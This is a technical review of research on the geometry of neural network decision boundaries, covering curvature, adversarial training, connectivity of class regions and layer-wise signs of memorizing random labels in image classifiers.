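In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) object to an MNIST example that produces grokking by using only 1,000 training digits and multiplying the initial weights by more than four. The network ended with about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a standard older method, reached nearly 98%. Before test accuracy rose, the last hidden layer became less useful to a newly trained linear classifier. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay in test accuracy disappeared.

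Humayun and colleagues used the same kind of inflated weights to produce delayed generalization on MNIST, and Walker and colleagues measured their speed-ups in this set-up. The criticism doesn't apply to the delayed robustness that Humayun and colleagues found with ordinary initial weights.

Chou and colleagues considered the grokking genuine in modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks. They measured the fewest random dimensions that kept the classes in the last hidden layer linearly separable. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20% to 80% of this measure's improvement on training data came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the final layer's weights were changing in a direction that favoured the training examples. The hidden layers were therefore already acquiring structured features while the network still appeared to be memorizing. At that stage, a complicated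 boundary seen from a hidden layer may come from the weights after it.

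## Boundary curvature in ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Densely packed linear regions allow a decision boundary to bend, but how much it bends can only be determined by measuring the boundary itself. Paiton and colleagues made detailed measurements of boundaries in ordinary image classifiers and in ones that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered by an attack. The adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries, although they were no better at classifying new images and sometimes worse.

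### From second derivatives to curvature

To measure the curvature of the boundary between classes i and j, we take the difference between the two class scores, F = fᵢ − fⱼ. F is zero on the boundary, and its gradient ∇F, the list of its slopes in each coordinate, is perpendicular to the boundary. For a direction v of length one that runs along the boundary,

curvature along v = −(second derivative of F along v) / |∇F|.

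In an n-dimensional space, n − 1 independent directions run along the boundary. We find the direction with the greatest curvature, then the direction with the greatest curvature at right angles to it, and so on. The curvatures in these directions are the principal curvatures. They are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a linear map that describes how the boundary curves in every direction at a point.

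Suppose class i fills a disc of radius r, with F = r² − x² − y². On the circle around the disc, the gradient has length 2r and the second derivative in every direction is −2. The curvature is therefore 2/(2r) = 1/r, so a disc of radius 0.1 has curvature 10 and a disc of radius 10 has curvature 0.1. Doubling both class scores doubles both the second derivative and the gradient, so the curvature doesn't change. The curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around class i, as it does here, and negative where the boundary bulges into class i.

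Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier papers got this calculation wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. A formula from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis was off by an average of 24 on a circle of radius 1, where the right answer is 1. The formula uses the gradient to remove the perpendicular direction without first scaling the gradient to length one.

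*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) does scale the gradient, and its errors were much smaller. On a sphere, its formula gives the n − 1 correct curvatures plus an extra zero for the perpendicular direction. That zero alone produces an average error of 1/(nr), which matches every error that Paiton and colleagues report for this formula. For a CIFAR-10 image, it would be one extra zero among 3,072 values, so the correction hardly affects the 2016 results. Paiton and colleagues also acknowledge that the earlier papers may have computed the right values for the cases they studied.

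### Boundaries made of flat pieces

In a ReLU network, the curvature formula gives zero almost everywhere, because the boundary is flat within each linear region. The boundary bends only at the creases between these flat pieces, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

One way to avoid this problem is to measure the creases directly. Balestriero and colleagues define curvature in such networks by comparing the boundary's orientation in adjacent regions. The units' biases do not affect this comparison because they shift the flat pieces without turning them, though they still help determine where the creases lie.

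Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with a smoother unit, the exponential linear unit, which outputs z when its weighted input z is positive and eᶻ − 1 when it is negative. Its slope is continuous at zero, although its second derivative still jumps there. The replacement had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack.

A third option is to keep the ReLU units and measure over a finite distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared the slope of the training loss at an image x with the slope a distance h away in direction z:

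(∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)) / h.

The value of h determines which bends affect the measurement. If h is tiny, both points usually lie in the same linear region, while a larger h captures the combined effect of many bends. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) uses an even coarser definition. It fits the largest possible ball on one side of the boundary at each point and defines curvature as one divided by the smallest of these radii.

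### What adversarial training changes

Paiton and colleagues studied two network designs on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. They had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. From each of 100 test images, ten per class, they searched for the boundary as follows:

1. Find the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class, keeping every pixel value within its allowed range.
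2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Continue until there are 50 changes, all at right angles to one another.
4. Pick 100 random directions in the space that these changes span, and search along each for the boundary.

The boundary mostly stayed close to the image in random directions between those the search found. Its distance from the image grew slowly and smoothly as the team added dimensions, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. In the ordinary ResNet-50, a change of length 0.25 along the tenth direction cut accuracy from 95.25% to 10.48%, while a change of the same length along the adversarially trained network's own tenth direction left its accuracy at 90.83%.

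The team measured curvature using 50 images and the first ten directions for each. They found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point. On average, the boundary between an image and its adversarial examples curved more than the boundary between two test images. It also curved more within the space spanned by the adversarial directions than within spaces spanned by random ones.

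Adversarial training flattened both kinds of boundary, with a larger effect close to the images. Some of that larger effect could follow from distance alone. At the boundary point nearest to an image, a positive curvature can't exceed one divided by the distance, because a tighter curve around the image would bring another part of the boundary closer. The nearest boundary point was typically about 0.1 away in the ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.5 and 1 away in the adversarially trained one, so the limit on positive curvature fell from about 10 to between 1 and 2. This limit doesn't apply to negative curvatures, and it can't explain why the boundary between test images also became flatter.

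The team repeated the curvature measurements on WideResNet-70 with ten images and eight directions, and the results were largely the same. They conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy does.

Curvature therefore followed robustness more closely than generalization. The flatter ResNet-50 was 4.4 percentage points less accurate on ordinary test images. The team found broadly similar patterns on MNIST, where the ordinary and adversarially trained networks had nearly identical test accuracy, 98.59% and 98.56%. But a change of length 2 in the most damaging direction reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.77%, and the adversarially trained network's only to 68.99%.

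The comparison is only indirect evidence for the diagnostic claim, because none of these networks had to memorize random labels. It does show that curvature can differ greatly between networks of the same design for reasons other than how well they generalize.

### Curved directions that many images share

The idea that curvature makes networks vulnerable dates back to at least 2017, when Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used it in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* to explain why adding the same small change to most images can make a network misclassify them.

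Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from an image, and the boundary there is an arc of curvature κ that curves around the image. If the image moves sideways, parallel to the boundary at that point, it reaches the arc after a distance of √(2/κ − 1), which is 1 for κ = 1 and about 4.4 for κ = 0.1. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it by moving sideways. When the boundaries near many images curve in the same sideways direction, one change in that direction can push all of those images across.

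The team looked for such directions in LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the second derivatives along the boundary near 100 training images and kept the most positively curved directions. Random vectors built from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, and were only a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. An earlier search algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. In most other directions, the boundary was almost flat.

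This result can hold even though Paiton and colleagues found that the average curvature near images in ordinary networks tended to be negative. An average over thousands of directions can be negative even if the curvature in a few of them is strongly positive.

These directions complicate the diagnostic claim. They worked on images that the team hadn't used to find them, and they partly matched the curved directions of a second network with a different design. Their cause is common to many examples, so this curvature is unlikely to come from features that serve particular training images. But it may not come from structured features either, since the experiment doesn't show that these directions help the network classify new images.

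### Training for low curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) asked whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it. They trained an existing ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples. The decision boundary became visibly flatter and the loss much less curved, and accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 0.2% to 56.9%.

They also derived a limit on how small a successful attack can be. Let g be the steepness of the loss at an image, c the increase in loss needed to change the prediction, and ν the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction. If the loss is close to quadratic near the image, the smallest successful change has length at least

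(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g and c both equal to 1, this value is close to 1 when ν is near zero and falls to 0.5 when ν is 4. If the other quantities stay the same, more curvature therefore allows smaller attacks.

To test for a causal effect, they trained networks without adversarial examples and instead penalized changes in the loss's slope over a short distance. They then attacked the networks by changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

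| Training | ResNet-18, original images | ResNet-18, attacked images | WideResNet, original images | WideResNet, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The curvature penalty produced most of the robustness of adversarial training, which is good evidence that curvature itself matters for robustness. It also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the original images by almost 14 percentage points. Accuracy should not have fallen so far if low curvature indicated features that help on new examples.

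However, the penalty applies to the curvature of the loss, which is different from the curvature of the boundary. For example, a linear classifier has a flat boundary, but its usual training loss is curved. The experiment is therefore less direct evidence for a link between boundary curvature and robustness than the measurements by Paiton and colleagues.

Curvature may still matter for generalization within adversarial training. Such training often overfits, so accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent this and also weaken double descent. This result concerns the curvature of each unit's response rather than that of the decision boundary, and the benefit is robustness that carries over to new images.

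### When robustness needs more pieces

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*. They argue that robust training can require a more complex boundary, meaning one with more flat segments.

If an example lies at (0, 0.5) and its two nearest neighbours from another class lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), a straight line can separate the example from its neighbours. But if the network must give the same class to every point within 0.6 of the example, the boundary has to bend. The disc formed by those points is far from both neighbours but crosses the line between them, so no straight boundary can keep the whole disc on one side and both neighbours on the other.

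Kienitz and colleagues apply this to images with n pixel values. For each image, they take the n nearest neighbours from another class and find the blend of those neighbours that is closest to the image. The shortest of these distances gives a threshold for the data set. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 0.578, less than half of 2.751, the distance between the two closest images of different classes. For MNIST, the closest blends are far enough away that the argument gives no reason to expect a more complex boundary.

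Kienitz and colleagues then compared thirteen published robust networks with versions of the same designs that they retrained in the ordinary way. They tested the networks on 132 blends that lay unusually close to a CIFAR-10 image. In the four pairs they describe in detail, the robust networks gave the blend the same class as the image in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary ones. The researchers infer that the robust networks have more complex boundaries, but this conclusion depends on the geometric argument because they did not count segments in the trained networks.

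The two sets of findings are compatible because a boundary can have more pieces and still bend less sharply. A square turns by 90 degrees at each corner, while a regular polygon with 40 sides turns by only 9. Attack size also matters. Paiton and colleagues' robust networks were trained against changes of size 0.5, just below the CIFAR-10 threshold. The limit of 8 per pixel value in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests allows changes with a total length of up to about 1.74, well above the threshold.

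Beyond the threshold, robust training may also force a network to memorize. Most of the 132 blends were blurs with no recognizable object, so assigning them a class amounts to adding label noise. When Kienitz and colleagues added a larger set of blends to the training data, each labeled with the class of its nearby image, accuracy on the original training images held up but test accuracy fell. They assume that a network doesn't enclose each blend in its own small region, based on evidence that deep networks form connected class regions.

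### Measuring the size of the boundary

A boundary can be complicated without being curved, like the four parallel lines in the tent-map network A. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* proposes measuring the size of the boundary within a chosen part of the space, which would capture this kind of complexity. The size is a length for a curve in a plane and an area for a surface in three dimensions.

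Measuring that size directly is impractical for images, so the method thickens the boundary by a small distance ε on both sides and measures the volume of the resulting layer. For a sphere of radius r, the layer has volume

2ε · 4πr² + (8/3)πε³.

The first term is the thickness times the area. The second comes from the curvature and becomes negligible when ε is small. Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula extends this to smooth surfaces in any number of dimensions.

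The team estimated the volume as the share of 100,000 random points that changed class within ε when attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. They sampled around training images and, separately, around boundary points between images of different classes. They trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step.

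In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), test accuracy was highest at or slightly above the dropout rate that gave the least boundary around the training images. But the amount of boundary between classes generally grew with dropout. In fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the data and the optimizer, and on Fashion-MNIST accuracy was highest at the dropout rate that gave the most boundary between classes.

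Boundary volume thus seems more closely related to generalization than curvature is, at least in convolutional networks and near the training data. But it could be underestimated in tests of memorization, because networks usually need long training to memorize random labels. According to the paper, when networks are trained far past their best test loss, the loss often has almost no slope at points away from the boundary, so the attack fails and the measured volume is too low.

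### Curvature inside the network

All of these measurements on trained networks were made on the boundary in input space. The curvature formula also applies at a hidden layer, with the activations as coordinates and F computed by the remaining layers. But rescaling units changes curvature, so the activations would need a common scale first.

In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) examined a hidden layer but did not measure curvature. They generated realistic images almost exactly on the boundary and counted how often the predicted class changed along straight lines between them. The results were consistent with a second measure, based on linear separability in the last hidden layer. The boundary between two classes is flat in that layer, so the second measure must reflect how the images are arranged around the boundary, not its shape.

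*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* reports boundary curvature layer by layer, but only for networks with random weights. The networks had smooth units, 1,000 per layer, and weights large enough that nearby inputs moved apart from one layer to the next. The researchers placed a flat boundary in the final layer and computed its principal curvatures in each earlier layer. The largest positive and negative curvatures grew exponentially towards the input.

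Networks that have learned nothing can therefore have a boundary that is strongly curved at the input and flat at the end. Random networks can serve as a baseline for judging trained ones, as the paper suggests. They can do the same for counts of linear regions.

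## Connected class regions in networks that are easily fooled

A slice can make a connected class region look broken up. If we cut horizontally through an arch halfway up, the cut shows two separate discs, one for each leg, even though the legs meet at the top. A slice can also miss a region completely, as a cut above the arch would.

Fragmentation, the number of patches on a slice through input or activation space, is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of connected pieces in the full space. Two points in the same patch are also connected in the full space, because the path joining them on the slice exists there too. But a path outside the slice may join points in different patches of the same class, so fragmentation can overcount the pieces. It can also undercount them, because a slice can miss parts of a class region.

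*Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) distinguishes adversarial examples in small, isolated pieces of a class region from those in parts that stick out but remain attached to the rest. The attached parts can also look isolated on a slice through the region.

### Paths between images of the same class

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, searched for paths between images that CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, put in the same class. Their search worked as follows:

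1. Draw a straight line between the two images and check the predicted class at closely spaced points.
2. If the line leaves the class, take its midpoint. If the midpoint is outside the class, move it back in with the smallest possible change.
3. Repeat with each half of the path until every point checked is in the class.

The experiments used 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two real images, a real image and an adversarial example, and a real image and random noise altered to get the same prediction. For all three, the results suggested that a path always exists between the two images in a pair. Three other network designs gave similar results.

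The paths between images averaged ten intermediate points but were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path that short can't stray from the line by more than about 0.7% of the distance between the images. On one slice, the straight line between two images crossed the regions of four other classes, but a slightly bent path avoided them all.

The regions were not convex, however. A random blend of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, and blends of more images stayed in it much less often. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results for correctly classified images of ships. Of the straight lines between two of these images, 89% stayed in the class, and chains of lines that stayed in the class connected every pair.

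These searches check only a finite number of points, so a path could cross a very thin strip of another class unnoticed. Fawzi and colleagues spaced their points at about one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images and considered this check conservative.

### Connected regions without learning

Connected class regions can exist without training. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths along which the loss for a class stays low, a stricter condition than keeping the same prediction. They found such paths in trained networks, and they also found one between two artificially generated inputs in a ResNet-18 with random weights. That path needed four straight segments, while two were usually enough between real images in a trained network.

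Vrabel and colleagues suggest that class regions are connected because the input space has so many dimensions. Suppose we divide the space into small cubes and randomly mark 1% of them as belonging to a class. In a plane, each square has four neighbours, so a marked square usually has no marked neighbour. In 3,072 dimensions, each cube has 6,144 neighbours, about 61 of them marked, so long chains of marked cubes are almost unavoidable. In real networks the cubes are not independent, because nearby inputs produce similar outputs. Vrabel and colleagues present the general claim as a conjecture.

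In some networks, every class region must be connected. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proves this for networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The proof assumes that no layer is wider than the one before it and that the hidden layers' weight matrices have full rank. It starts at the last hidden layer, where each region is convex, and works backwards, showing that each region stays connected at every layer.

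The theorem doesn't depend on how the network got its weights, so it also covers networks of this kind that have memorized random labels. It doesn't extend to ordinary ReLU networks, for which Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample.

### Filling loops with surfaces

A region can be connected and still have a hole, like a washer. A connected region is simply connected if every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, every loop is the edge of some disc-like surface inside the region.

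Only some holes stop a loop from shrinking to a point. In a room, a loop of string around a floor-to-ceiling pillar can't shrink to a point, but a loop around a ball can slip over the top. Similarly, a patch of "dog" surrounded by "cat" on a slice looks like a hole in the cat region, but a surface that fills a loop around the patch may be able to bulge out of the slice and avoid it.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether such surfaces exist. They took four images with the same predicted class and joined them in a loop, using the path search of Fawzi and colleagues. The initial surface was a blend of the four images,

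(1 − u)(1 − v)x₁ + u(1 − v)x₂ + uvx₃ + (1 − u)vx₄,

with u and v running from 0 to 1. They then refined it while keeping the loop fixed:

1. Check the predicted class on a grid of points across the surface. If every point is in the class, accept the surface.
2. Otherwise, split it into four tiles. If a new corner inside the loop is outside the class, repair it by moving it a short way back across the boundary.
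3. Check each tile in the same way and split those that fail. Accept a tile without checking its interior if its corners are in the class and no more than a distance τ apart.
4. If any tiles still meet neither test after 14 rounds of splitting, count the loop as unresolved.

The usual value of τ was equivalent to changing every pixel by half a brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

The procedure filled all 6,000 loops tested, one for each of the 1,000 classes in each of six ImageNet classifiers. Some loops needed much more splitting than others. In Swin-T, a transformer, 41.5% of the initial surfaces passed without splitting, and the average surface had 4,462 tiles. In DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, only 6.5% passed without splitting, and the average surface had 24,248 tiles.

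In three surfaces that the researchers examined closely, no repair moved a new corner more than about a tenth of τ from the average of the neighbouring corners, though these small moves can add up over many rounds.

### Trained and random networks

Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and random networks on CIFAR-100. An untrained network put all 10,000 test images in one class, so they subtracted each class's average score over the test images before choosing the highest score. After this correction, 75 to 77 classes had enough images to test, with ten loops per class.

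| Network | Loops filled | Median number of tiles | Share of initial surface in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first run | 1,000 of 1,000 | 7,960 | 84% |
| Trained, second run | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8,482 | 81% |
| Adjusted random, first run | 394 of 770 | 64,564 | 6% |
| Adjusted random, second run | 483 of 750 | 60,690 | 7% |

The procedure filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted random ones. About 82% of the initial surface was in the right class for the trained networks, compared with 7% for the random ones. The 643 unresolved loops may go around real holes, or they may need more rounds of splitting.

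The two groups differ in more than training. The adjustment creates boundaries among test images that the original random network didn't separate at all, so it may be partly responsible for the difficult loops. The comparison also provides little evidence about memorization, since the trained networks learned from correct labels.

The number of tiles didn't follow accuracy during training either. In one run, the median was about 26,000 after one pass through the data, 6,500 after three and 16,000 after thirty, while test accuracy rose from 25% to 42% and then 68%. Within a typical class, the hardest loop needed 30 to 40 times as many tiles as the easiest. The tile count is therefore a poor measure of how well a network generalizes.

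### Holes that the test can miss

To check that their procedure could fail when it should, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a known hole. The region formed a ring in two of its 3,072 coordinates and placed no limits on the others, so a loop around the hole couldn't be shrunk to a point without leaving the region. With a hole of radius 24τ, such a loop was still unresolved after 14 rounds, with 14,732 tiles failing both tests. A loop that didn't go around the hole needed only one tile.

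The procedure left the loop unresolved for every tested hole with a radius of at least τ. When the radius was τ/2 or less, it missed the hole and accepted a surface. Real classifiers could have holes this narrow, and the limit might differ for holes of other shapes.

The accepted surfaces may not lie entirely inside the class, either. The researchers checked 8,450 points on two finished surfaces and found six with the wrong class, all in tiles that had passed because of their size. The surfaces can also pass through images that don't resemble anything in nature or have pixel values outside the allowed range. The experiment is good evidence that large holes are rare among the loops tested, but it doesn't prove that the regions are simply connected.

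### A boundary close to every image

Networks whose class regions appear connected can still be very easy to fool. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16, one of the designs in the loop experiment, to 39.8% with changes of at most 0.001 per pixel value. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-S, a larger relative of another design in the experiment, fell from 82.7% to 15.9% under the weakest attack and to zero under the next.

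This is possible because a region can be in one piece and still extend close to every image of another class. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from an image of one class, such as a goose, and moved towards an image of another, such as a dog. At each step they removed the part of the move that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then made a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked almost exactly like the dog, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

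For an ordinary ResNet-50, average confidence in the original class was 0.96 along the straight line from the first image to the last. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the class region as star-like, with perhaps as many limbs as there are images in all the other classes. In this description, the boundary passes close to each dog because a limb of the goose region ends nearby.

A slice through the goose and two of these lookalikes contains two limbs and some of the space between them. In the ordinary ResNet-50, average confidence in the starting image's class, such as "goose", was 0.56 over the triangle between the three images. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50 it was 0.83, so the space between the limbs was mostly filled in. The adversarially trained network still had a lookalike for almost any target image, but the lookalike generally differed more from the target than in the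 ordinary network.

Connections between parts of a region can even cause vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to put a handwritten 1 in one class when it was nearly upright and in another when it was tilted 15 to 20 degrees to either side. The correct "tilted" region has two separate pieces, but their theorem guaranteed that this network's region had only one. They found a path from a left-tilted digit to a right-tilted one that passed through a slightly altered upright digit, and the network confidently classified every image they checked along the path as tilted. A more fragmented region would have been more accurate.

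*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes that many adversarial examples lie on "bridges" between parts of a class. A classifier became more robust when it was trained without images that networks consistently misclassified, as expected if fitting those images required bridges. But removing difficult images could help for other reasons, and the researchers could not locate the bridges.

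Even the simplest boundary can be close to nearly everything in a high-dimensional space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, divided into two equal halves. The share of the sphere that lies in one half or within a distance ε of it is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

On an ordinary sphere, about 55% of the surface is in one half or within 0.1 of it. With n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the share is all but about one part in seven million. Almost every point in the other half is therefore close to the boundary, even though each half is a single piece. The same limit applies to any region that covers at least half the sphere, whatever its shape or number of pieces. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of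 the data matters more for robustness than the number of dimensions.

### What a slice can miss

A slice with only one patch can hide adversarial vulnerability. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat and 0.1 away. The distance to the boundary is then 0.1/cos θ in a direction at angle θ to the shortest route. For a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/55, which puts the boundary 5.5 away. A slice in random directions would therefore show a large patch of one class around the image, even though a change of just over 0.1 could push it across the boundary.

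Fragmentation and vulnerability may still rise together in some networks, because a function that changes sharply between images can produce both. But a class region can be connected even when the count is high. A low count doesn't prove that the region's images are far from the boundary, so measuring vulnerability requires searching for the nearest boundary in all directions.

These tests on trained networks were all in input space, but one implication carries over to hidden layers. Nguyen and colleagues use the fact that a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. If a class region is connected in input space, the activations its inputs produce at any layer are also connected, so they all lie in one piece of the class region there. Two islands of the same class on a hidden-layer slice must then belong to the same piece if inputs can produce activations in both. If no input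 can produce activations in an island, it may be separate, but it doesn't affect the network's predictions.

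## Layers that have learned random labels and layers that have learned patterns

The decision boundary at a hidden layer depends on every layer after it, so it is only indirect evidence about that layer's features. Random labels increase fragmentation, slightly raise region counts on MNIST and delay the late fall in local complexity, but none of these effects shows where the memorized features are. Other measures start from the activations that real inputs produce at a layer, and researchers have used two of them to compare layer by layer how networks trained on true and random labels differ.

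### Compressing the activations of one class

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, reasoned that a network that has learned a pattern should treat images of the same class alike in its deep layers. If a layer has q units and receives n images, its activations form a table A with n rows and q columns. After a ReLU, no entry is negative. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates A by the product of two smaller tables, U and V, that also have no negative entries, and makes

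‖A − UV‖²

as small as possible. The k rows of V are patterns of activation across the units, and U lists how much of each pattern goes into each image. The patterns can add up but never cancel.

The smallest k that reproduces A exactly is the non-negative rank. Suppose four images produce these activations in four units:

(1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1).

We need four patterns without subtraction but only three with it, since the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first. A pattern can contribute to an image only if all its units are on for that image, so the non-negative rank depends heavily on which units are on for which images.

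The rank is related to the layer's linear regions. If all the images turn on the same units, they lie in one activation region of the layer. Complicated on/off patterns require a high rank, but a high rank doesn't imply complicated patterns, because images in the same region can still have varied activations.

Computing the exact rank is intractable for large tables, so Collins and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with their closest approximation using k patterns and fed the result into the rest of the network. They repeated this for many values of k and took the area under the curve of accuracy against k. A large area means a few patterns preserve most of the accuracy.

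The researchers trained 60 networks with 11 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, ten at each of six levels of label randomization, from no random labels to all random labels. Every network fitted its training labels. They then compressed the activations of 50 images from one class at a time.

Up to about the sixth layer, networks with partly random labels behaved much like those with true labels. From there to the tenth layer, the more random labels a network had learned, the more accuracy it lost under compression. In the last convolutional layer, the images of each class came together again. Collins and colleagues interpret these stages as feature extraction, memorization and clustering. The process appeared to start in earlier layers in networks trained on completely random labels, so these networks didn't fit the trend at any fixed layer.

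The batches seem to be grouped by training label. In a network trained on random labels, a "cat" batch would then include trucks and ships, and the middle layers may need more patterns because the images are more varied. High rank would show that a layer does not yet represent these images similarly, which is different from storing each one.

The method also worked without artificial label noise. Across 96 networks with different training settings, the area correlated at −0.82 with the generalization error, compared with −0.61 for switching off random units. In three training runs, the area peaked almost exactly when the test error was lowest.

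Compression only tests points close to real activations, whereas a slice also covers the space between them. Collins and colleagues point out that rescaling a unit does not change the exact non-negative rank. Rescaling can still change the approximations they used, because errors in a unit with larger activations count for more.

### The entropy of on/off patterns

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, ignored the sizes of the activations and recorded only whether each unit was on. They define a layer's complexity as the entropy of its on/off patterns:

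complexity = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the share of inputs that produce pattern z. If two units are each on for half the inputs, the entropy is 2 bits when they switch independently and 1 bit when they always switch together.

In a fully connected network, each pattern across all the units corresponds to an activation region in input space. Entropy, unlike a region count, depends on how many inputs fall in each region, so empty regions add nothing. Two regions that share the inputs equally give 1 bit, but if 99% of the inputs fall in one of them, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. In convolutional layers, Janik and Witaszczyk treat each position in an image as a separate input, so their measure describes responses to small patches rather than the regions that contain whole images.

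ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels in five runs. Three runs reached between 94% and 99% accuracy on the training data, while the other two stalled at 24% and 34%. In the three successful runs, entropy per unit was relatively high throughout the network, but the effective number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary was high only in the last block of layers.

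High entropy isn't specific to memorization. Entropy also rose with the difficulty of ordinary data sets, and when Janik and Witaszczyk cut images into tiles and shuffled them. They trained the random-label networks without weight decay and measured them on training images, but used weight decay and test images for the other networks, which weakens the comparison with true labels.

Entropy and boundary complexity can rank layers in opposite orders, as they do for the first layers of the tent-map networks A and B. When x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, A's first layer has two equally common on/off patterns, giving an entropy of 1 bit, and B's has eight, giving 3 bits. But fragmentation is higher in A, with 5 patches compared with 2 in B. Entropy depends on how the network has divided the inputs so far, while the boundary depends on what later layers still have to do.

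Network B, which is closer to a lookup table, has the higher entropy here. But the measure doesn't use labels, so we can't tell from it whether B's labels followed a rule.

### A toy model with a known answer

In an image classifier, nobody knows the true features well enough to check such measures against them. The toy model of Henighan and colleagues makes this possible. It compresses an input x to two activations and reconstructs it as

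x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each of the 10,000 input coordinates is nonzero with probability 1/1,000, so an input typically has about ten nonzero coordinates. The input coordinates are the general features by construction, so the researchers can check whether the network has arranged its two-dimensional activation space around them or around the training examples.

They do this with a score for each training example i, whose activation is hᵢ:

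dimensionality = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)².

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all the training examples. An example that has a direction to itself scores 1. If T examples sit at the corners of a regular polygon, each scores 2/T. Replacing the activations with the columns of W gives the corresponding score for each input coordinate.

With small training sets, the scores matched the polygon of examples, and with about 5,000 or more examples, they matched the pentagon of coordinates. At sizes in between, the arrangement was messy and hard to interpret, and the error on new data peaked, so double descent occurred without any wrong labels.

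Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and reported the results in comments published with the paper. Jermyn found the same three regimes, but the general features appeared only at about 20,000 examples. Jermyn then varied how often the coordinates were nonzero. In networks with two hidden units, the general features appeared once each coordinate had been nonzero roughly ten times in the training data.

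In another of Jermyn's tests, one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, and the network learned a separate corner for that example, next to four general features. Even a layer with two units can therefore contain both general features and a feature for a single example.

The toy model reconstructs inputs and has no classes, so it has no decision boundary, but each output unit switches on and off along a line in the plane of activations. Henighan and colleagues did not count the linear regions these lines form before and after the transition, but doing so would test part of the diagnostic claim against a known answer.

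### Last layers or scattered units

Comparing decision boundaries between successive layers might help find memorized features if those features are located in particular layers. Researchers disagree about whether they are. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, reports evidence that networks memorize mislabelled examples in their last layers, but also evidence that the units responsible are scattered across many layers.

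In 2021, Robert Baldock and others made an influential case that networks learn random labels in their last layers. They looked for the earliest layer at which an example's nearest neighbours in activation space indicate the label the network has learned for it. For mislabelled images, that layer was among the last few. Cory Stephenson and others reached a similar conclusion that year from the geometry of each class's activations.

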